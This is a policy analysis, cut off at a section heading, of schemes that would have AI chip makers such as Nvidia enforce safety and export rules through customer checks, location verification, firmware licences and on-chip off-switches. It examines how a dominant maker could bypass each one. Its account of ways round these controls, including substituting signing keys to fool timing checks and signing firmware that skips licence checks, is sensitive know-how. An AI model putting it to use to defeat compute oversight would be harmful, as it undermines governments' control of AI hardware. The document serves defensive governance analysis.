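# Relying on chip makers to enforce AI safety rules, and the risk that a dominant GPU vendor bypasses them

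## AI chips, the firms that make them, and the question of trust

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Others are custom accelerators such as Google's TPU. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together in a data centre, so researchers and legislators have proposed using the hardware to enforce safety rules, meaning requirements on who may have AI chips, where the chips may be, or what may run on them. Many of these proposals would leave much of the enforcement to the chip maker, the firm that designs and sells the chip. It would turn away some customers, check where its chips are, or build controls into them. This relies on the maker's own compliance, and one maker, Nvidia, supplies much of the market.

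### From design to use

An Nvidia chip passes through several firms before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip and writes the software that comes with it, but owns no factory. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists Nvidia's heavy reliance on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the risks of holding the stock. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other firms' designs. It made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. TSMC controls the production line and can refuse an order, but it also has trouble knowing who its customers are. CSIS relays an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

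Finished chips go to firms that assemble them into servers. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among the firm's direct customers. These intermediaries decide where the servers go next, and the customer Nvidia bills is often not the eventual user. In the report's *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

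Many of the servers go to cloud companies, which install them, rent out their computing power, and control the buildings and customer accounts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and can suspend customers who break the rules. The end user chooses which program to run and may be in a different country from the chip. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote use, CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

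### What the maker keeps after the sale

Nvidia keeps some control over a chip through firmware even as ownership passes down the supply chain. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's own functions, such as starting up, managing power and performing security checks. A chip normally accepts only firmware that its maker has signed.

The signature depends on a pair of numbers. The maker keeps one secret (the signing key) and builds data for the matching public number into the chip at manufacture. To release an update, the maker combines it with the signing key to produce a signature. The chip checks that signature against the public number and does not run the code if the check fails. Because only the maker has the signing key, it can produce a valid signature for altered firmware and a customer cannot.

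Attestation uses the same mathematics to let a chip prove its identity, or what software it is running, to a distant party through a signed statement. Typically, the checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with a short fingerprint of its firmware, and signs the reply with its own secret key. The checker verifies the signature, then looks at a certificate in which the maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

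Much of this technology already exists. According to Ansari, a report by the US research organisation RAND lists the relevant features of Nvidia's H100 GPU: keys fused onto the chip at manufacture, a start-up check of signed firmware, and attestation. In August 2026 Nvidia said that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for running AI models on private data, uses Nvidia GPUs with these protections.

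A valid attestation proves that a chip the maker has certified is running firmware with a particular fingerprint, but not that the firmware does what the maker claims. If the maker signs a version with a safety check left out, the chip will still correctly report that it is running signed firmware. An outsider would notice the omission only if they knew which fingerprint to expect and had reason to trust the code behind it.

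### Why rule-makers turned to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual case for regulating hardware. Large training runs are detectable because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Computing power can be measured, so a rule can set a threshold. A few firms dominate the key steps of chip production, including design and fabrication.

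That last property makes political agreement look feasible. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips with fine enough features as of 2023. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, points out that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only those countries would have to agree.

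Concentration also creates the main difficulty. If a rule reaches most of the world's AI chips by binding one firm, that firm can undo most of the rule's effect by bypassing it. A market with twenty makers would be harder to regulate, but it would matter less if any one of them defected.

The leverage may not last, either. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) observes that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability, so rules targeting that capability have to cover more and more chips. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated over roughly the years it would take for the more ambitious mechanisms to be developed and spread.

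### From a forum post to bills in Congress

An early version of the idea appeared in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023), a June post on the discussion forum LessWrong. porby, who doubted that the idea was new, noted that Nvidia supplied most of the hardware anyone could buy and already used the licence terms for its drivers to steer data-centre customers towards its more expensive products. A regulator could build on this with chips that would run only signed drivers and would stop working unless they received a periodic signal from the regulator.

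porby expected Nvidia to go along with even onerous rules if they made life harder for its competitors, and put this under the heading "Align greed with oversight". The post also assumed that the main AI developers operate in countries where large companies mostly obey the law. For a proposal aimed at careless or mildly evasive companies that is a fair assumption. It leaves open what happens if the firm supplying the drivers is the one that disobeys.

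In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some restrictions. The CNAS and RAND reports followed in January 2024. CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a valid operating licence where the rules required one. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. RAND described similar mechanisms, including one that would cut a chip to 1% of its performance if its licence lapsed.

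*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a minimal licensing system could be delivered as a firmware update, potentially within a year for existing chips with the right security features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) had a broader purpose, shifting the emphasis from keeping chips out of certain countries to checking how developers build and run AI.

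Congress has taken up the narrower part with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which concerns where exported chips are. Eastland reported in December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. A bill closer to porby's scheme may follow. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster of Illinois plans a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

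Unlike these bills, a 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes making chips check whether an AI model is safe. A GPU would refuse to load a powerful model that lacked a safety certificate, much as a browser warns about a website without one. The post leaves open who would issue the certificates and how they would establish that a model is safe. It also raises the question of why Nvidia, which has grown rich on demand for its chips, would agree to restrict what customers can run on them. porby thought greed could be made to serve the rule, but three years later the same motive looks like the main obstacle. Both views could be right, since a rule's effect on a chip maker's profits depends on whether it shuts out competitors or customers.

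### Setting the rule, enforcing it, obeying it

Any safety rule involves three roles: someone sets the rule, someone enforces it, and someone has to obey it. When a government relies on a chip maker to enforce a rule on its customers, the maker tends to be both the enforcer and one of the parties that has to obey.

US export controls restrict chip makers but also rely on them for much of the daily enforcement. The Commerce Department sets the rules and has broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Makers need a licence for restricted sales. According to CNAS, the system relies on exporters to check buyers against the Entity List, the government's list of blacklisted organisations, and as of late 2024 neither exporters nor officials had a reliable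 way of knowing who held a chip after export.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department could audit them (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). It also said it would check customer sites after delivery. The firm whose sales the rules restrict would therefore also supply the verification tool and inspect the customers.

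It is legitimate for chip makers to enforce AI safety rules. Banks do something similar when they screen customers for money laundering, and a chip maker knows its chips better than any agency does. The arrangement becomes a problem only when strict enforcement costs the maker money. CNAS's design allows a regulator to hold one of the keys, since the licence key comes from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". This helps less than one might expect, because if the maker still writes and signs the firmware that reads the licence, it can sign a version that ignores the licence.

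### What export controls can and cannot show

Practical experience with hardware-level enforcement so far comes from export controls, not from limits on dangerous AI. Ansari rates export controls as the form furthest along in operation, and says off-switches inside the chip still need research and development. Export controls also have aims other than AI safety. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* traces the US system to a 1949 law meant to protect the domestic economy, advance foreign policy and strengthen national security.

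The record on export controls is decent evidence about how a chip maker polices its buyers when sales are at stake, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a safety rule threatened its main business. Export rules mostly concern where a chip is and who has it, while a rule against dangerous training would depend on what the chip is computing, which is harder to observe. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that nobody has systematically tested the better classifiers against users who try to fool them. A safety rule would also apply to customers headquartered in the United States, who provided 69% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue and whom export controls affect much less.

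### Robustness, and the argument to be tested

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on tamper-resistant hardware, says governments must be able to assure that no credible effort could flout safety rules. CNAS likewise wants on-chip mechanisms (security features in the chip or its firmware that check or enforce a rule) to work while adversaries are trying to defeat them, and it counts a company evading regulations as an adversary. But CNAS wants the hardware hardened against an attacker with physical access to the chip, and a chip maker that holds the signing key would not need physical access to defeat the mechanisms.

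Here, a scheme is robust if it still works when a party it relies on acts against it for its own gain. Ansari argues that hardware for governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. By the same reasoning, a scheme could be robust against a chip maker that is able to cheat, if others would find out in time and could respond.

The case against relying on the maker can be stated as four premises. In the first, "bypass" means that the maker does something, or deliberately fails to do something, that stops the rule from working on chips it covers and violates the maker's duty or promise.

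1. The maker can bypass the rule, unnoticed for long enough to matter.
2. It may gain more from the bypass than it loses.
3. Outside pressure, from governments, customers, suppliers, investors, staff and rivals, may then fail to stop it.
4. No other safeguard fills the gap.

If all four premises hold, the scheme is not robust, because it would depend on Nvidia and other chip makers choosing not to cheat. This does not mean that any of them will. A defender of the scheme needs to refute only one premise, but that is harder than it sounds because the premises support one another. Customers cannot punish a bypass they have not noticed, so secrecy weakens outside pressure. If they have nowhere else to buy, the maker also loses less when they do notice. Multiplying separate probability estimates for the four premises would therefore tend to understate the risk.

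How long a violation must go undetected to matter depends on the rule. A regulator that discovers a diverted shipment after six months may still recover the chips or stop the next shipment. But a prohibited training run can finish in that time, and disabling the chips afterwards would not stop anyone who has the resulting model file from copying it.

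## Four ways to enforce rules through chips, and what each asks of the maker

How easily a maker could bypass a rule depends on which jobs the scheme leaves to the maker. Most proposals are versions of one of four schemes. The maker can check its customers and refuse to sell to some of them. Servers can verify roughly where each chip is. A chip can require an operating licence and stop or slow down without one. Or designers can spread off-switches through the whole chip, so that no part runs for long without permission.

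These schemes differ widely in readiness. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or is already in use. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" looks plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings indicate whether engineers could build a mechanism, not whether a maker would run it honestly.

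### Customer checks and refusal to sell

Customer checks need no special hardware. Before a sale, the exporter (Nvidia, a server builder such as Dell, or a distributor) collects the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts, mainly to check that the buyer is not a front for a restricted company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that in high-risk cases exporters also find out who ultimately owns the buyer, ask where the chips will be located and what they will be used for, and compare every name with the government's lists of blacklisted, sanctioned and military buyers. Commercial software can do much of this screening, but its results are only as accurate as the company records it uses.

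The maker enforces the rules once, before the chips ship, by controlling supply. The scheme involves no cryptographic keys. US rules require an exporter to ask questions when it sees a red flag, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's business. They also forbid exporters to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from saying what the chips are for.

Liability weakens after the first sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Resellers are liable under US law, but many are small firms abroad, and US officials would need foreign governments' help to see their records.

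Suppose a young company in a third country orders 4,000 GPUs through a reseller and gives a data centre as the delivery address. A conscientious maker would ask whether the site has enough power to run them, but a less conscientious one could accept the form without checking. The paperwork would look complete in both cases. The scheme needs the maker to investigate buyers even when doing so could lose it the sale. If the chips later turn up somewhere else, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the maker deliberately avoided checking or made an honest mistake.

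Independent auditors could narrow this gap. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security accredit auditors to review exporters' checks, which it does not do now. They acknowledge that the exporter decides which customers to report as having crossed the threshold for an audit, so an exporter that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave some out. The Bureau could catch omissions by comparing the reports with the export licences and shipment records it already holds. But the Bureau is short of staff and has outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would be enough.

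Avellar and Grunewald class these checks as established but only moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can get around them. Ansari rates export controls on hardware as "currently deployable". He gives customer checks the lower rating of "near-term", but he means checks by cloud companies on people who rent computing power. These are harder because a customer refused by one cloud company can spread the work over several others.

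### Location verification

Customer checks end at delivery, but location verification can continue for as long as the chip is running. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200, according to IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Signal travel times are harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

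The check uses a landmark server, a server at a known location. The server starts a clock and asks the chip for an attestation, a signed reply to a fresh random number. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock, verifies the reply and converts the elapsed time into the chip's maximum distance from the server.

It matters whether the chip or the server does the timing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip firm Rambus describes a version in which the chip measures its own distance from, say, Google's servers. The owner of a private data centre can then set up impostor servers beside the chip, so that it wrongly measures its distance from Google as 5 milliseconds. To prevent this, the chip would also have to authenticate the servers.

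Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the elapsed time counts:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the replying device is at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because the 10 milliseconds also include the chip's signing time and any network detours. If the landmark server is in Singapore, the device could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but not in one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

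*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a quick reply shows that a device is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. The operator can always add delay, and the internet adds plenty of its own. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. A regulator can respond by treating a chip as possibly in a forbidden country unless it replies fast enough to rule that out. For this to be fair to honest owners, there must be landmark servers near most data centres. In the tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the check located one GPU to within 79 km in a region with many servers, and another only to within 298 km where the nearest server was farther away.

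The limit of 200 km per millisecond isn't absolute either, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the same 10 milliseconds would allow for a distance of 1,500 km. A cautious regulator might prefer to assume 300 km per millisecond, since no signal can travel faster. But a chip within 1,000 km would then have to reply within 6.7 milliseconds to prove it. IAPS tried this stricter limit on real network timings and thought that chips might wrongly fail it in more than half of cases.

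### The key behind the distance

The calculation locates whatever device signed the reply. It locates the GPU only if the GPU's signing key exists nowhere else.

Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU 5,000 km away and leaves a small computer next to the landmark server. Without the GPU's key, the small computer can only forward each random number to the GPU and wait for the signed answer. That round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds in fibre, so the server can no longer rule out that the GPU is in the forbidden country. With a copy of the key, the small computer can sign the number itself and reply in 2 milliseconds. Because the signature is valid and the certificate is genuine, the server wrongly places the GPU within 200 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore makes the whole method conditional on owners being unable to read the keys in their chips.

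An owner with a good laboratory might be able to extract these keys, but only one chip at a time. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the security features that hold the keys to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that attackers could potentially extract the keys with focused ion beams or laser microscopes.

The maker has easier routes. Some makers put a key into each chip at the factory, as Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering it does, and a maker that handles the keys could keep copies. Even if each chip generates its own key and never reveals it, the maker still signs the certificates. It could certify a key in another device as belonging to a genuine GPU, and a landmark server could not detect the substitution.

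Tee and Happel would replace the key with a physical fingerprint. When many parts of a GPU race to update the same counter, the order in which they reach it differs from one GPU to the next, because no two GPUs are identical. Before sale, someone records each GPU's pattern for a range of random starting values. The server later requests the pattern for one of those values. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, this method identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time with one attempt and 100% of the time with two.

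The sample is small, and the method is hard to combine with the timing check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so speeding up the calculation by just 1% would free 29 milliseconds, enough by the formula above to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might gain time this way, for example by overclocking the GPU. The server also has to trust whoever recorded the original patterns. If the maker recorded them, it could enter the pattern of a different GPU.

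### Who would run the location checks

The H100 already has an identity key and attestation, so commercial chips contain much of what location verification needs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a demonstration on H100s worked with servers rented from Google. Location verification still needs firmware that answers the checks automatically and a network of landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. The 2024 IAPS report had expected a total of less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. These estimates all go back to IAPS, so they do not corroborate one another, but even the highest is small for a firm of Nvidia's size.

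Ansari rates the software version as near-term and a version with strongly tamper-resistant hardware as requiring R&D. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that one such hardware version, which would seal the chip and a separate security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and fit. Trade associations have called for a long technical review before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location verification, replies that Nvidia has called the software version "technically feasible to develop". Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing the technology, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

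Nvidia's version estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, so Nvidia would be vouching for the location of its own products, as it does with its Fleet Intelligence tool. Avellar and Grunewald's own plan also has the makers set up the landmark network and write the firmware, while exporters or end users start the checks when the Bureau asks for them. The maker would then control every technical element: the certificates, the firmware, the clocks and the record of results. IAPS warns that an attacker who takes over a landmark server can report false times without touching the network. A maker that runs the servers could report false times without having to take them over.

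Outsiders could take over part of this work fairly easily. Anyone with the maker's public certificate data can check a chip's signature, so a regulator could run its own landmark servers if the firmware responded to them. The regulator would then run the clocks and keep the records, but the maker would still control the certificates and the firmware.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing method as highly effective, and more effective than customer checks. Their rating assumes the adversaries are state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind fronts, and brokers who sell to forbidden destinations, but not a dishonest maker. The method also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. It can only report that a chip is in the wrong place, and stopping the chip requires a way to keep it from working.

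### Operating licences

An operating licence is a small signed file that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. The scheme is usually called offline licensing because the chip can check the file without contacting anyone. The chip needs a meter to count its work and a throttle to slow or stop it when the allowance runs out.

The chip's operator asks a licence provider, which would normally be a regulator, for a licence. If the provider agrees, it writes a file containing the amount of work allowed, the chip's identification number, and a serial number for the licence, and signs the file with its secret key. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody should be able to alter. It also checks that the identification number is its own and that the licence is newer than the last one it accepted. Then the meter starts counting down the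 allowed work.

The signature in the file keeps operators from writing their own licences. The serial number keeps them from using a licence twice on the same chip, and the identification number keeps them from using it on a second chip.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie favours metering clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. They are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with, and they track the number of operations in AI training well enough. A one-week licence for a processor running at two billion cycles a second would allow about 1.2 million billion cycles. Shorter licences give the regulator tighter control but create more paperwork for the operator. GPUs already count many such quantities, but Ansari points out that engineers designed these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them.

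Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions in processors they already own. In Petrie's minimal design for AI chips, the chip must verify its firmware, have secure memory that keeps its contents without power, and block older firmware, which an operator could otherwise reinstall to avoid the licence check. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. Someone would still have to write the licensing firmware, set up a body to issue licences, and load the firmware onto every chip the rule covers.

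Petrie's 2024 estimate of about a year seems to conflict with Ansari's rating, two years later, of hardware-enforced licensing as requiring R&D, probably because the two assume different opponents. A firmware licence could soon deter companies that want to avoid fees or reporting, and Ansari agrees that signed firmware can in principle deal with such companies. His lower rating applies to versions that would have to withstand an opponent with physical access and a large budget.

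Neither opponent is the maker. As with CNAS's design, a regulator that held the licence key would still depend on the maker's firmware to read the licence. The maker could also weaken the scheme without changing the firmware, by giving 1,000 chips the same identification number so that one licence would run all of them.

A regulator could test for this by buying some chips, letting their licences lapse and seeing whether they slow down. That would catch a maker that had dropped the check from every chip, but not one that had signed special firmware for a single large customer, unless the regulator could also inspect that customer's machines. The scheme therefore depends on the maker never signing firmware that lets a covered chip run without a licence, for as long as the chips are in use.

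Petrie suggests that licensing might let a maker sell to customers whom export restrictions would otherwise rule out. That would give the maker a reason to install the licence check, but less reason to keep it strict once those customers have begun to buy.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the licence check from firmware into the circuitry. An attacker who defeats a firmware check unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's newer design, from September 2025, puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. If most of the blocks shut down, the chip's results are useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

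Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work. An owner cannot reuse a licence because it is valid for only one random number. Petrie estimates the chance that a block repeats a number for which a licence already exists at about 1 in 10 trillion trillion, assuming a million chips over five years.

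An "off" signal may not reach a chip that a thief has shielded and disconnected, but a chip that needs new licences stops without a signal, because the thief cannot produce them.

The blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract. Designers wire the authoriser's public key into the circuit, and the secret key stays elsewhere. Petrie suggests dividing control of the secret key among several independent parties, so that none could approve use alone. The chip maker does not have to be one of them. Petrie leaves the choice open but mentions domestic regulators and the member states of an international agreement.

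Each block uses ordinary circuits with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who infer secrets from power use or disrupt the chip's voltage. Even if the blocks had to be several times larger, they would take up only a few percent of the chip, so size alone is unlikely to make the idea impractical.

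Time is the more serious obstacle, because no firmware update can add the blocks to existing chips. The leading designers would have to build them into a future generation, which takes years, and then wait for the new chips to replace the old ones. A mistake could also block legitimate users, and if the authorisers lost every copy of their key, the chips would stop working permanently. Many governments would object to foreign control over such a switch even if it never failed.

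A maker that wants to cheat can undo firmware licensing at any point in a chip's life by signing an update, but to defeat embedded blocks it has to act before the chip leaves the factory. It could wire in a second public number for which it held the secret key, or leave a route through the chip that no block controls. More subtly, it could weaken the random number generators so that they repeated values, which would let customers reuse old licences they had kept. Petrie concedes that the integrity of these generators is hard to verify, and would include some blocks that work without them.

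These changes would leave physical evidence in every chip that had them. Petrie proposes that auditors review the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits. He says outside trust "relies on detailed investigation into the design, manufacturing, and key provisioning". The sample would have to include chips customers already have, because a maker could otherwise pass the audit and build a special batch for a favoured buyer.

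### How much each scheme depends on the maker

Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors who want to avoid costs or reporting, well-resourced groups outside government, and nation states. The maker doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Signed firmware is the main defence against commercial actors, but the maker signs the firmware. The closest match in Ansari's analysis is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which spreads to a whole production run. He considers this the more serious threat from nation states. A maker could insert such a backdoor in the course of its normal work.

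The enforcement methods that are most ready to use also depend most on the maker. Customer checks are already in use but leave almost every judgement to the seller, while embedded off-switches would leave it far fewer but are still only proposals. Ansari finds a similar mismatch for international treaties, where the mechanisms most needed for verification are the least mature.

Customer checks need the most trust in the maker because it can defeat them by neglect, without producing any false record. Location verification on the maker's own servers needs somewhat less, because the maker would have to act to defeat it, such as by certifying a false key or altering a result. Outsiders would still have little to compare its answers with. Firmware licences need less trust again if a regulator holds the licence key, because the maker would then have to sign dishonest code, which someone might find.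 Embedded off-switches need the least, provided outsiders hold the keys and inspect the chips. If the maker held the authorisation key, it could license any customer it liked, and the scheme would need almost as much trust as customer checks.

| Scheme, from most trust to least | What outsiders control | What the maker must do honestly | Ansari's feasibility rating | Trust in the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
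| Customer checks and refusal to sell | Export licences and blacklists | Investigate buyers, follow up red flags, turn down doubtful sales | Export controls: currently deployable. Checks by cloud companies: near-term | Very high |
| Location verification on the maker's servers | No technical element | Certify only keys inside genuine chips, keep no copies, sign sound firmware, report true times | Software version: near-term. Tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D | High |
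| Operating licences in firmware | The licence key, if a regulator holds it | Never sign firmware that skips the check, count work correctly, give each chip its own number | Requires R&D | Fairly high |
| Embedded off-switches | The authorisation keys, design audits and inspection of sample chips | Wire in only the agreed public number, leave no way round the blocks, build every batch to the audited design | Requires R&D | Lowest of the four, mostly before the chip leaves the factory |

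## What it means for a maker to bypass the rule

Every scheme relies on the maker for some task it could do dishonestly, even if only during chip design. The argument's first premise is that a maker could use this to stop a rule from working, and that outsiders would notice too late. Testing this premise requires distinguishing cheating by the maker from the many other ways a rule can fail.

### What counts as a bypass

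A maker bypasses the rule when it deliberately keeps the rule from working and, in doing so, breaks a duty or promise. The duty usually comes from a law or a licence condition. The promise may be voluntary, such as an assurance to a regulator that the maker's chips will stop when their licences run out.

A customer can defeat the rule by smuggling servers to a forbidden country, and an owner can defeat it by tampering with a GPU to extract its keys. Careless work by the maker may make either easier, but they count as a maker bypass only if the maker helped or chose not to look. Most disputes are about whether the maker chose not to look, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips that US officials have investigated over possible diversion to China. US export rules forbid sellers to avoid the facts on purpose, but officials still have to show that a seller's ignorance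 was deliberate.

Unintentional security flaws don't count as bypasses either. Chips and firmware are so complicated that makers keep finding mistakes after the sale. A flaw becomes a bypass if the maker has committed to keeping the mechanism secure, learns that the flaw defeats it, and decides not to fix it because a repair would reduce sales. For a while, outsiders can't tell an honest maker from a dishonest one. The difference lies in when the maker learned of the flaw and what it did next, and the evidence for that is mostly in its own files.

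Lobbying against a rule is not a bypass, even if it succeeds, because the rule applies until the government changes it. Designing a new chip that falls just under the rule's threshold is not a bypass either. Nvidia has done this several times for the Chinese market. The US export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing power with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, so the company sold China the A800, which exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and set new limits that covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with computing power low enough to comply. The government restricted the H20 as well in 2025, but had reversed this by July 2025, as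 CSIS recounts.

Nvidia sold its downgraded chips openly, so officials who disliked them could rewrite the rule, as they did about a year after the first version. They can't respond to a bypass until somebody finds it. China gets powerful chips in both cases, which is a fair complaint about the threshold for someone trying to keep computing power out of China. Counting lawful sales as bypasses also distorts the statistics. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 1 million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. A downgraded chip that meets the rules needs no grey market, so the figure probably includes a lot of lawful sales.

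Exemptions that a government requests are harder to classify. If the United States made a safety rule and then quietly told Nvidia to exempt a defence contractor, Nvidia would not breach any duty to the United States by complying. If the rule came from an international agreement, the other members could reasonably call the same exemption a bypass, because they had accepted limits on the understanding that they would apply to everyone's chips.

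### The powers a maker has

A maker can bypass a rule because its ordinary business gives it powers over the chip. The broadest is the power to approve firmware by signing it. A newly signed version can change chips that customers installed years ago, and the maker can sign it for every chip or only for some.

The maker certifies the identities of chips, so it decides which devices count as genuine. It can abuse this role by vouching for a false device or by leaving real chips out of the records. A regulator that works from the maker's list of serial numbers will never ask about a chip that isn't on it.

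Makers also build special versions of their chips for particular buyers, which is normal in the industry and usually harmless. The H20, for example, was built for a whole country. A version that ignored a safety rule could differ from the standard chip only in a setting, and the buyer might be the only party outside the company that ever had one.

If the maker runs the checking service, it can weaken the rule without falsifying anything. It decides how often to check each chip, how large a discrepancy to tolerate and which failures to report to the regulator. Lenient choices on all three could let many chips through, and the maker would have a plausible technical excuse for each. It could also leave a known flaw unrepaired just by giving the repair a low priority.

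The last power is easy to overlook because most rules take effect when someone sells or exports a chip. A maker that keeps chips for its own data centres has no buyer to check and nothing to export. Nvidia runs its own supercomputers, so a rule on training would have to cover it as a user of chips too. *Nvidia doesn't just sell shovels*, a short forum post, criticises discussions of AI governance for treating Nvidia as something to regulate and overlooking that it might want to lead the AI race itself. The post calls the extreme case, in which Nvidia cuts off everyone else and races ahead, rather unlikely. It also says that Nvidia "likely has backdoor access" to its chips, but it gives no evidence and rates its own claims only slightly above shower thoughts. A company that signs a chip's firmware would not need a backdoor, because it can already change what the chip does.

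*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's AI development. The RAND-led working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, cites untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges facing checks built into chips. Outside inspection of finished chips might help, but the paper lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design among the research problems still to solve.

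There is no public evidence that a maker of AI chips has used these powers to defeat a safety rule, which is unsurprising because hardly any such rules exist. The closest precedents come from gaming cards, office computers, cipher machines and cars.

### A limit undone by the maker's own software

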